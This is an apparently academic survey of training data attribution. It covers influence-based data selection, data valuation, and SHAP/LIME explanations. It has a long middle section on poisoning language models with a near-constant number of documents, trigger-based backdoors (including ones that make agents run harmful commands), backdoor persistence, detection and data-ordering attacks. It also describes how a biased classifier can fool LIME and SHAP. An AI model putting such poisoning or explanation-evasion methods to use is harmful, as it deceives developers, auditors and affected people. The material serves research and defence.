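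Their own method picks samples one at a time and lowers each candidate's score by its overlap with the samples already chosen. They tested it by choosing 13,534 instruction examples (questions or requests with model answers) from a pool of about 270,000 to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks and repeated the training five times. The table compares their method with LESS, which compares the gradients of candidates with those of the target task, and with RDS+ and NV-Embed, which compare texts by their embeddings.

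| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | Average without AQuA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 69.4 | 46.8 |
| Highest first-order influence | 57.3 | 63.4 | 19.4 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 69.9 | 41.8 |
| RDS+ | 61.1 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| NV-Embed | 61.8 | 70.7 | 58.0 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.8 | 72.8 | 52.7 |

The interaction-aware method scored highest on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. The method in the second row is the most useful comparison because it differs only in leaving out the interaction term. It did worse than random selection on six tasks and scored less than half as much on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

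The evidence that random selection beats the other rivals, LESS and NV-Embed, is weaker. Both scored below 9% on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test with five options per question. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the models had trouble with the answer format. Without AQuA, both score slightly higher than random selection.

### When random selection wins

Most tests of selection methods use small pools. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 with selecting 10,000 from a pool of 5.8 million, training Llama 2 7B on each selection. Several methods did worse with the larger pool, even though it contained everything in the smaller one. Selecting the examples with the highest loss gave an average score of 34.2 with the small pool and 30.4 with the large one, while random selection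 stayed at about 41. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.2% of the large one, and a stricter cutoff selects more of the examples that a method's score misjudges. For instance, examples with extremely high loss are often garbled.

RDS+ was the main exception, improving from 46.4 to 50.5. It also takes little compute, and when Ivison and colleagues counted the compute spent on selection, it still beat random selection by about two points when choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more. But in the Llama-3.1 experiment, RDS+ scored below random selection on average, mostly because of one reading task, so a method's rank in one of these studies is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

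Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, looked for the source of such disagreements by varying one component at a time. They held the LESS gradients fixed and compared several rules for selecting candidates using the same similarities. One rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any example of the target task and keeps the top scorers. It did consistently worse than the others on three of five tasks, probably because its picks cluster around a few of the target examples. Cycling through the target examples and picking the closest remaining candidate to each tended to work best for small selections.

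As the selected sets grew from 500 towards 10,000 examples, their advantage over randomly chosen sets shrank, and on some tasks random choice matched or beat popular methods. In some settings, even the strongest methods did no better than the model before any instruction training. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a different pool, there was no longer a consistently best method at any size.

They also prove an upper limit on how much a selection close to the target task can gain over a random one of size $B$. The term that depends most on $B$ falls as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the representation. The advantage in the experiments also shrinks as $B$ grows, but by much more than this term does. With the 8,192 dimensions used in their comparison, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers the term by only 0.04%. The theorem could explain the experiments only if the intrinsic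 dimension, which they don't measure, is far lower.

Examples whose gradients were closer to the target task also reliably produced a lower loss on it, but not always better answers, so an influence score computed for loss can be a poor guide to answer quality. Among the closest tenth of the pool, examples picked by a text embedding gave better test results than those picked by gradients on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

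Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, found that choosing samples by individual influence and by joint influence gives different selections after about a hundred picks, fewer than a model processes in one training step. They describe individual scoring as an independence assumption. Independence here means that the samples' contributions add up, whether or not the samples were drawn independently.

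Yu and colleagues trained a small model to predict the joint effect of pairs of texts, lowering the prediction for pairs that resemble each other. The texts it selected raised the average score on 22 tests by 10% over random selection for a language model with 412 million parameters, but by only 4% for one with 1.4 billion. At the larger size, a classifier for educational text and Quad, the method of *Harnessing Diversity for Important Data Selection in Pretraining Large Language Models* (2024), both scored slightly below random selection. Quad groups texts into clusters and favours clusters that have high influence or that it has rarely used, and its low score shows that aiming for diversity is evidently not enough by itself. Random selection was a strong baseline here because the pool had already been heavily filtered and deduplicated.

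### Pruning data and paying for it

Pruning discards the samples that seem to matter least. Applied to the six points from the beginning, a rule that discards every point whose removal changes the slope by less than 0.05 would delete five of them. Each deletion would be harmless on its own, but together they leave a single point, which does not determine a line. Recomputing the scores after each removal is safer but takes much more computation.

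The same difficulty arises when a company wants to pay people for their data. Suppose two people had each contributed one copy of (10, 4). Removing either copy alone would change the slope by only 0.03, while removing both would change it by 0.75. The Shapley value divides the full 0.75 between them. If the other four points are always present, the first copy to arrive changes the slope by 0.72 and the second by 0.03, and averaging over both orders gives each contributor 0.375. This share doesn't show whether the data improved the estimate. If the true slope was 1, the two contributors are equally responsible for moving the estimate away from it.

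Koh and colleagues used summed influence to value the work of people who wrote sentence pairs for MultiNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The number of examples a worker wrote, up to 35,000, did not predict that worker's influence on test performance. Workers who improved the model on one genre of text often made it worse on another, so their value depended on what the buyer wanted the model to do. The estimates agreed fairly well with the effects measured by retraining (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86), but the model was simple and got only half of the test questions right, so estimates for the same workers might differ with a better model.

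### Explaining an output by its training examples

Feature attributions explain a prediction by parts of the input, whereas influence scores explain it by training examples. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets a positive score for a text classifier to mean that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that training example. The few examples with the highest scores then serve as the explanation. It is hard to check whether those examples are responsible for the prediction, because in an ordinary training set nobody knows which examples are.

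Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created cases where it is at least partly known which training sentences mattered. They picked a property, such as the correct use of reflexive pronouns, and trained one language model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained it. Then they kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Apart from chance variation between training runs, the removed sentences must have made the difference on these items. The researchers could then test whether influence scores would identify those sentences.

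The models resembled GPT2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The test items came in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They counted how many of the top ten had the property. With the largest training set, the best figures were:

| Property | Share of the top ten that had it |
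|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions; words like "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, in two different corpora | 35% and 26% |

Even the lowest of these figures is far above chance, since some facts had only about ten supporting sentences among five million. But an ordinary keyword search found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, so a method can score well on that test without revealing anything about how the model learned. For facts, influence scores did better than the keyword search. Methods that estimated the Hessian also did better than one that ignored it and compared raw gradients, as expected from the derivation.

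Many of the supposed misses were loosely relevant. For a reflexive pronoun, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could also teach the model to match a pronoun to its noun. For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

The experiment supports the claim that highly ranked sentences tend to be related to the output. It doesn't show that the ten sentences in an explanation caused the output, because Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the whole set of relevant sentences, never without the top ten alone. The comparison with an incorrect sentence also made the task easier. Users don't normally supply one, and without it the rankings for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were much less reliable. The team trained each model only once, although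 influence scores are known to vary between training runs.

The design also requires the property to be "independent", meaning that particular training examples carry it and that it doesn't emerge from interactions among many. The rest of this research gives reason to doubt this assumption. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is an idealisation, and chose properties for which it seemed plausible.

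It fits facts badly. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model knew only 261 that the other model didn't. The influence test covered only those 261, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model pieces together from many scattered mentions. Each mention's score may then be close to zero, as with the two copies of (10, 4), and a list of the ten highest would explain very little. Retraining without the top ten, and again without ten random sentences on the same subject, would show how much such a list explains.

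## Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

In data poisoning experiments, researchers know which documents cause a model's behaviour because they add those documents themselves. In several recent experiments, more clean data did not dilute the poison, although it would have if every sample had equal influence, and in one it made the poison stronger.

### From a share of the data to a count

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look hard to poison because developers train them on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter. If poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training data is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 155,000 for one with 13 billion.

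*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly deteriorated. The last column below gives approximate final values from Anthropic's published curves.

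| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but all of them learned it from 250. The smallest model showed the weakest effect, although poison made up the largest share of its data. If the effect depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 at every model size.

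The larger models had more parameters as well as more clean data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. Each model acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. This is good evidence against dilution at a fixed model size, but only over a fourfold range in the amount of text.

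Their fine-tuning experiments covered a hundredfold range. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, while a few poisoned samples taught it to comply when a trigger was present. They summarised the success rate with $k$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$ as

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 samples to 100,000 requires only three or four more poisoned samples for the same success rate, whereas a constant share would require a hundred times as many. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same runs. The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with a backdoor that switched its answers to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples.

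### Clean data that cannot contradict the poison

One explanation is that the poisoned samples occupy a region of input space that contains no clean data, so nothing contradicts them. To see how this would work, let $w$ be the strength with which a model associates the trigger with the behaviour. Each of $k$ poisoned documents pulls $w$ towards 1. Each clean document that happens to contain the trigger pulls it towards 0, and other documents have no effect. If a proportion $q$ of the $n$ clean documents contain the trigger, the least-squares value is

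$$w=\frac{k}{k+qn}.$$

With 250 poisoned documents, this gives:

| Clean documents | Trigger never occurs in them | Occurs in one per million | Occurs in one per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 200 million | 1 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Clean data dilute the poison only if they contain the trigger. The calculation is too simple to explain why 100 documents failed, since a single poisoned document would be enough when $q=0$.

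*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) similarly argues in passing that, because the trigger almost never occurs in natural data, the easiest way for a model to fit the poisoned samples is to learn a shortcut from the trigger to the behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, although their fine-tuning results fit it. The clean samples they added in bulk were harmless requests without the trigger, from which a model learns little about how to answer a harmful request that contains it. A direct test would add the trigger to varying numbers of otherwise ordinary documents and check whether the attack needs more poisoned documents as that number grows.

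In the closest existing experiment, clean data strengthened the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, November 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can pick up traits from such data if a copy of itself produced the data. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data reduced the rate to zero.

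Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell whether German goes with the name or with the task, because the two always occur together. Clean lists show the task without the German and so leave the name as the better predictor. They express this as a regression in which the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger is

$$\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+s\,n_c)}.$$

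Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and $s$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, adding 100,000 clean samples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises the fraction from 0.03 to 0.76 if $s=1$ and leaves it at 0.03 if $s=0$. But clean data can't make up for too few poisoned samples. With 250 poisoned samples, the fraction stays below 0.15 no matter how many clean ones are added.

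The effect also occurred in a small image classifier. Its poisoned samples were handwritten digits of certain kinds, each with a small mark and a wrong label. On marked digits of other kinds, the classifier gave the attacker's label 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits of the poisoned kinds raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of digits of the other kinds lowered it to 6.2%.

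These experiments used small models and, apart from the classifier, only fine-tuning. They don't show what happens when clean data contain the trigger, so the explanation based on an empty region remains untested. The number of poisoned samples isn't the only thing that matters, though, because the same 5,000 lists had no visible effect in one training set and a strong effect in another. Testing the lists alone therefore couldn't have shown that they were harmless.

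### How long a backdoor lasts

Further clean training weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the effect faded slowly during continued pretraining, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, it nearly disappeared after 100,000 further clean samples. Training targeting the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor to below 30%.

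Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. Anthropic says the trend may not continue beyond 13 billion parameters. It also says attackers are limited less by the number of documents they can write than by the difficulty of getting them into a developer's training data.

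Two studies from 2026 tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training, and they found opposite effects of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a model run a harmful command when it worked as an agent on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, even after clean training as an agent, compared with 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A different trigger worked much less often, but it also worked best in the largest model. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

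*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a bias that needs no trigger. Poisoned public discussions made models prefer one of two competing answers. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The results of the two studies may differ because instruction training includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger.

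### Which data are vulnerable

If nearby clean data protect a model, some groups within a dataset should be harder to attack than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* reports a test of this on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each attack added poisoned points until the classifier misclassified at least half of a chosen group. In artificial two-dimensional data with well-separated classes, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack. Attacking one group in the middle took more than 800 poisoned points, because a line that misclassified it would also misclassify many of its neighbours.

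The same method gave a wide range of results on the Adult dataset, where the classifier uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Making it misclassify low earners who had never married took 1,490 poisoned points, while divorced low earners in craft and repair jobs took only 281. Group size did not clearly predict how hard a group was to attack. A better predictor was how much worse the classifier would fit the clean data if it made the errors the attacker wanted. Groups were often easier to attack if many similar people had high incomes, but some groups that matched in both this respect and size still differed greatly in difficulty. Similar people may protect a group less in a neural network, which can treat a small region separately, than in a linear classifier, which has to use one boundary for everyone.

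Attacks that aim to raise the error rate on all inputs are better understood in theory. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers resist such attacks when the classes are far apart and vary little internally, and the attacker is limited to a narrow range of inputs. They measured these properties along the direction that a classifier trained on clean data uses to separate the classes. They then compared them with the damage from the most effective known attacks, using poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

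| Task | Error before (%) | Increase (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Income (Adult) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam, borderline emails removed | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error rate before the attack was no protection, since the spam filter started with the fewest mistakes and suffered the most damage. Suya and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error after the best possible attack,

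$$L+\varepsilon\,\ell(R),$$

where $L$ is the clean classifier's average loss, $\varepsilon$ the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, $R$ the permitted range and $\ell$ the loss function. For a fixed number of poisoned samples, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as clean data accumulate, and the limit falls towards $L$. Dilution therefore does work against attacks on overall accuracy.

Language models seem to follow a similar rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text by an amount roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share. Clean test text resembles most of the training data, so that data counteracts the poison. A backdoor, by contrast, operates on inputs that the clean data hardly cover.

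The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, may connect the two cases. Under the conjecture, a dataset of $N$ samples can tolerate a number of poisoned samples proportional to $N/m$, where $m$ is the number of clean samples the most efficient learner needs to get a particular input right. For common inputs, $m$ is fairly small, and the tolerance grows with the dataset. But if relevant clean samples occur only once in a million, and there is no other way to learn the right answer, $m$ is at least about a million. A dataset of 100 million samples would then tolerate only about a hundred poisoned ones. The conjecture is hard to apply because $m$ is usually unknown.

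### Detecting poison by comparison with clean data

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (January 2025), Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues argued that poison cannot be both effective and exchangeable with clean data. Their test for poisoning uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. The set includes a label if the input paired with that label would not look unusual beside the existing data. If a new sample is exchangeable with the data, the set leaves out its true label with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a threshold the user chooses.

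The test computes two such sets for the same input, one from a dataset known to be clean and one from a suspect dataset. If the sets have no label in common, at least one of them omits the true label. For a sample exchangeable with both datasets, the probability that the sets share no label is at most $2\varepsilon$, or 10% for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Esfandiari and colleagues assume independent datasets and get 9.75%. A successful backdoor makes sets with no shared label much more common. For a picture of a cat with the trigger, the set from the clean data might contain "cat" and "dog" while the set from the poisoned data contains only "ship".

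The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack, which requires the poisoned data to allow only the attacker's label and the clean data to exclude it. A backdoor that worked on only 5% of triggered inputs could stay within the 10% limit. In practice, though, the test performed well on individual images. When 0.1% of the CIFAR10 training images were poisoned, it missed 2.4% of poisoned test images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. When only 0.01% were poisoned, it missed 6.4% of poisoned test images. At the same poisoning rate on a traffic-sign dataset, it missed 27.5%.

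The test can detect poison only by comparison with a clean dataset, because a poisoned dataset in random order is exchangeable on its own, like any shuffled pool. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs. The test also applies only to data with a fixed list of labels, and the theory covers attackers who alter existing samples. Adding 250 documents to a collection of web text meets neither condition, because the text has no such labels and the documents are new samples. A difference between the two datasets may also have an innocent cause, such as a new camera.

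### Changing only the order

An attacker can also influence training without adding or altering any samples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can slow or prevent learning, or even plant a backdoor. This is possible because models usually learn from small batches in sequence, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

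Suppose a model estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new value. The data are 50 zeros and 50 ones, and the estimate starts at 0.5. In random order, the final estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 around 0.5. It ends at 0.995 if all the zeros come first and at 0.005 if all the ones do. The samples are the same in every case, but the last ten values have 65% of the weight in the final estimate.

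The order of the samples also mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data. Poisoned samples were most effective when spread evenly through training. When they all came first, training on clean samples afterwards removed most of their effect. When they all came last, about 100 worked but 20 did not, and even 100 failed if the updates shrank towards the end of training.

An attack on the order of the data violates exchangeability in the sequence the model receives but leaves the samples unchanged, so inspecting them one by one can't reveal it. Testing whether neighbouring samples have similar features could detect a crude version, such as one that puts the zeros before the ones. Developers can prevent such an attack by reshuffling the data with random numbers that the attacker can't influence, but this doesn't remove poisoned documents.

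## Feature attributions computed on impossible inputs

Feature attribution methods score how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. A bank may use them when it has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a regulator may use them to check that race played no part. Many of these methods change some features while holding the others fixed, as though the features were independent. The iid assumption doesn't justify this, because it concerns only the rows of the dataset.

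### How LIME and SHAP query a model

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need no access to a model's internals. They send the model altered copies of an input and study its outputs. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, describe both. LIME adds random noise to the input $x$, records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered copy $z$, and fits a linear function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

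plus a penalty on the number of features $g$ uses. Here $D$ is a distance, so copies close to $x$ count for more. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP computes Shapley values with the features as players, so it needs the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models can't run with features missing. SHAP therefore fills the gaps with values from other samples and averages the outputs, which it can do in two ways:

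$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The marginal version draws the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ from the data regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version draws only values that occur together with them. Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two agree only when the features are independent.

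Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 using conditional Shapley values, but their estimation method computes marginal ones, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to marginal values.

When features are correlated, marginal sampling can create impossible inputs. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old loan applicant whose life stage is recorded as "middle". SHAP keeps the age and takes the other values from a 63-year-old, which produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The model never trained on such a person, but its output for this input still affects the explanation. In this example, SHAP ranks life stage as the most important feature.

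Lee and colleagues looked for such conflicts in nine datasets. On average, 64–74% of the feature subsets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule such as "age determines life stage". A stricter criterion raised the figure to 82–93% on some of the datasets, but it treats some possible combinations as impossible. In the example, the only 35-year-old applicant is self-employed, so the criterion rules out a 35-year-old with an employer. Even the lower figures may count violations of rules that hold only by coincidence, because software found some of the rules by searching the data.

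### Two models that agree on every real input

Two models can agree on every possible input and still differ widely on impossible ones. Suppose two features are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Model A returns $x_1$, and model B returns $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$. Since $x_1-x_2$ is zero for both possible inputs, no test on real data can distinguish the models. But on the impossible input (1, 0), A returns 1 and B returns 11. On (0, 1), A returns 0 and B returns −10.

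To explain the prediction for (1, 1), we first need the average output for each set of known features:

| Features known | A, marginal | B, marginal | A or B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For B with only $x_1$ known, the marginal version averages the outputs for (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1 and 11, and gets 6. With only $x_2$ known, it averages 1 and −10. The conditional version never uses the impossible inputs, because each feature determines the other.

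With two features, the Shapley value averages over the two orders in which we could learn them:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

For B, the marginal value of $x_1$ is $\frac12(6-0.5)+\frac12(1+4.5)=5.5$, and that of $x_2$ is $\frac12(-4.5-0.5)+\frac12(1-6)=-5$. For A, the same steps give 0.5 and 0. The conditional value is $\frac12(1-0.5)+\frac12(1-1)=0.25$ for each feature in both models. Each pair of values adds up to 0.5, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, but the marginal values for A and B are very different.

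LIME also gives the two models different attributions. If it adds noise to each feature separately and applies no penalty, it recovers any linear function exactly, so its coefficients are (1, 0) for A and (11, −10) for B.

Trained networks can differ in the same way, as Goldt and colleagues' pairs of digit classifiers did on inputs unlike digits. Marginal explanations of two such networks could therefore differ because of behaviour that would not appear on real digits.

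### Hiding bias from an explanation

A company could hide a biased model by exploiting the difference between real records and the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They started with classifiers that relied on race or gender to predict reoffending, violent crime or credit risk. They then altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, and trained a detector to tell the copies from the originals. The disguised classifier applied the biased rule to records the detector judged real, and a harmless rule to the rest.

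On real records, the disguised classifier made almost the same decisions as the original. LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first for the original classifier but attributed the disguised classifier's decisions to unrelated features.

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, with detectors of varying quality, measured by F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME worked until the detector's score reached about 0.75 and then failed quickly, while SHAP got gradually worse from about 0.5. Multiplying the two attributions for each feature worked better than either alone, but the researchers used detectors built for LIME and for SHAP, not one built for the combination. A feature that either method scores at zero also gets zero in the product, so completely fooling one method is enough to hide the feature.

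Other defences make the altered copies harder to recognise. Some take them from carefully chosen training samples or from a generative model. *EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) moves samples off the data manifold, at right angles to it, because this disturbs the distances between samples less than moving them along it. Suppose two samples are 1 apart. Moving each by 0.1 directly away from the other increases the distance by 0.2. Moving each by 0.1 in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them increases it by only about 0.02, since $\sqrt{1^2+0.2^2}\approx1.02$. Vu and colleagues prove that, for small moves off a flat surface, the worst-case change in distances is no greater than for moves along it.

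EMaP first maps the data to two or three dimensions. It then fits flat patches around the input to be explained and some training samples from each class, and adds noise perpendicular to each patch. On two image and two tabular datasets, detectors recognised these altered samples much less reliably than those of LIME or SHAP, even though the detectors were trained with full knowledge of EMaP's settings. After about four minutes of preparation, EMaP took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to explain an image, compared with about 0.75 for LIME.

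Vu and colleagues measured how well the detectors worked but did not test whether EMaP would expose a hidden bias. EMaP also needs a good low-dimensional description of the data. They say this can be very hard to obtain for complex data, and it may not exist if the data do not lie near a manifold.

EMaP would still explain models A and B differently. Its altered samples start from both (0, 0) and (1, 1) and move off the line $x_1=x_2$ at right angles, so a linear fit to them gives (1, 0) for A and (11, −10) for B, the same as LIME. Vu and colleagues consider this an advantage. In one of their illustrations, the data lie on a line that crosses the model's decision boundary, and samples on the line cannot show the angle at which it crosses. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include that angle if all real data lie on the line.

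### Describing the model or the data

Marginal values are often called "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", terms that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper. Model A ignores $x_2$, and only the marginal values show this. Someone relying on the conditional values might try to change A's prediction by changing $x_2$ alone, which would have no effect.

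Marginal values also show that B is fragile. If a faulty sensor reported (1, 0), B's output would jump from 1 to 11. Deployed models often receive data that differ from their training data, and attackers can submit inputs that never occur naturally, so developers have good reason to care how a model behaves off the manifold.

The case for conditional values is strongest when one feature is a proxy for another. Suppose $x_1$ records race, $x_2$ records a group of postcodes that always matches it, and model C returns $x_2$. C makes the same decisions as A, but its marginal values are (0, 0.5), so race appears irrelevant. The conditional values of (0.25, 0.25) show that race carries as much information about the decision as the postcode does. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* argues more generally that conditional values suit questions about which features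 carry information about a prediction, rather than questions about the effect of changing those features.

Both versions satisfy the Shapley axioms, including the rule that a player with no effect gets zero, so the axioms don't settle the dispute. For model A, $x_2$ has no effect in the marginal version, but it does in the conditional version, because learning $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

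Sometimes only one version of $v$ is possible. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have a dataset and a model's predictions but can't query the model. No such method could recover the marginal values of models A, B and C, because these values differ even though the models' predictions are identical on every real input. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting choices such as the version of $v$, because an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions.

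Neither version shows how features combine. For model A, the conditional values are (0.25, 0.25) because either feature alone is enough to predict the output. Suppose instead that the features are independent coin flips and the model returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, yet both versions also give (0.25, 0.25) for the input (1, 1). *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves more generally that SHAP cannot distinguish features that duplicate each other from features that are predictive only in combination.

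As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that adds up separate functions of single features. If it matches the accuracy of the original model, they say, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. The coin-flip example would fail this check, because no such sum can represent whether two features match. But model A is already such a sum, so it would pass even though its two features are redundant. In a test on photographs of birds, Enouen and Liu found a large gap in accuracy between the additive models and ordinary networks.

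### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values require a separate average output for nearly every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A dataset may also contain few or no samples that match the input on all the known features, so a statistical model has to estimate the averages.

The software package *shapr* offers two ways to estimate the model's average output conditional on the known features. One estimates the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, draws values from it, and averages the model's outputs. The other trains a regression model to predict the original model's output from the known features alone, since the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional average. For model B, regressing the output on $x_2$ gives the correct values, 0 when $x_2=0$ and 1 when $x_2=1$, without evaluating B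 on an impossible input.

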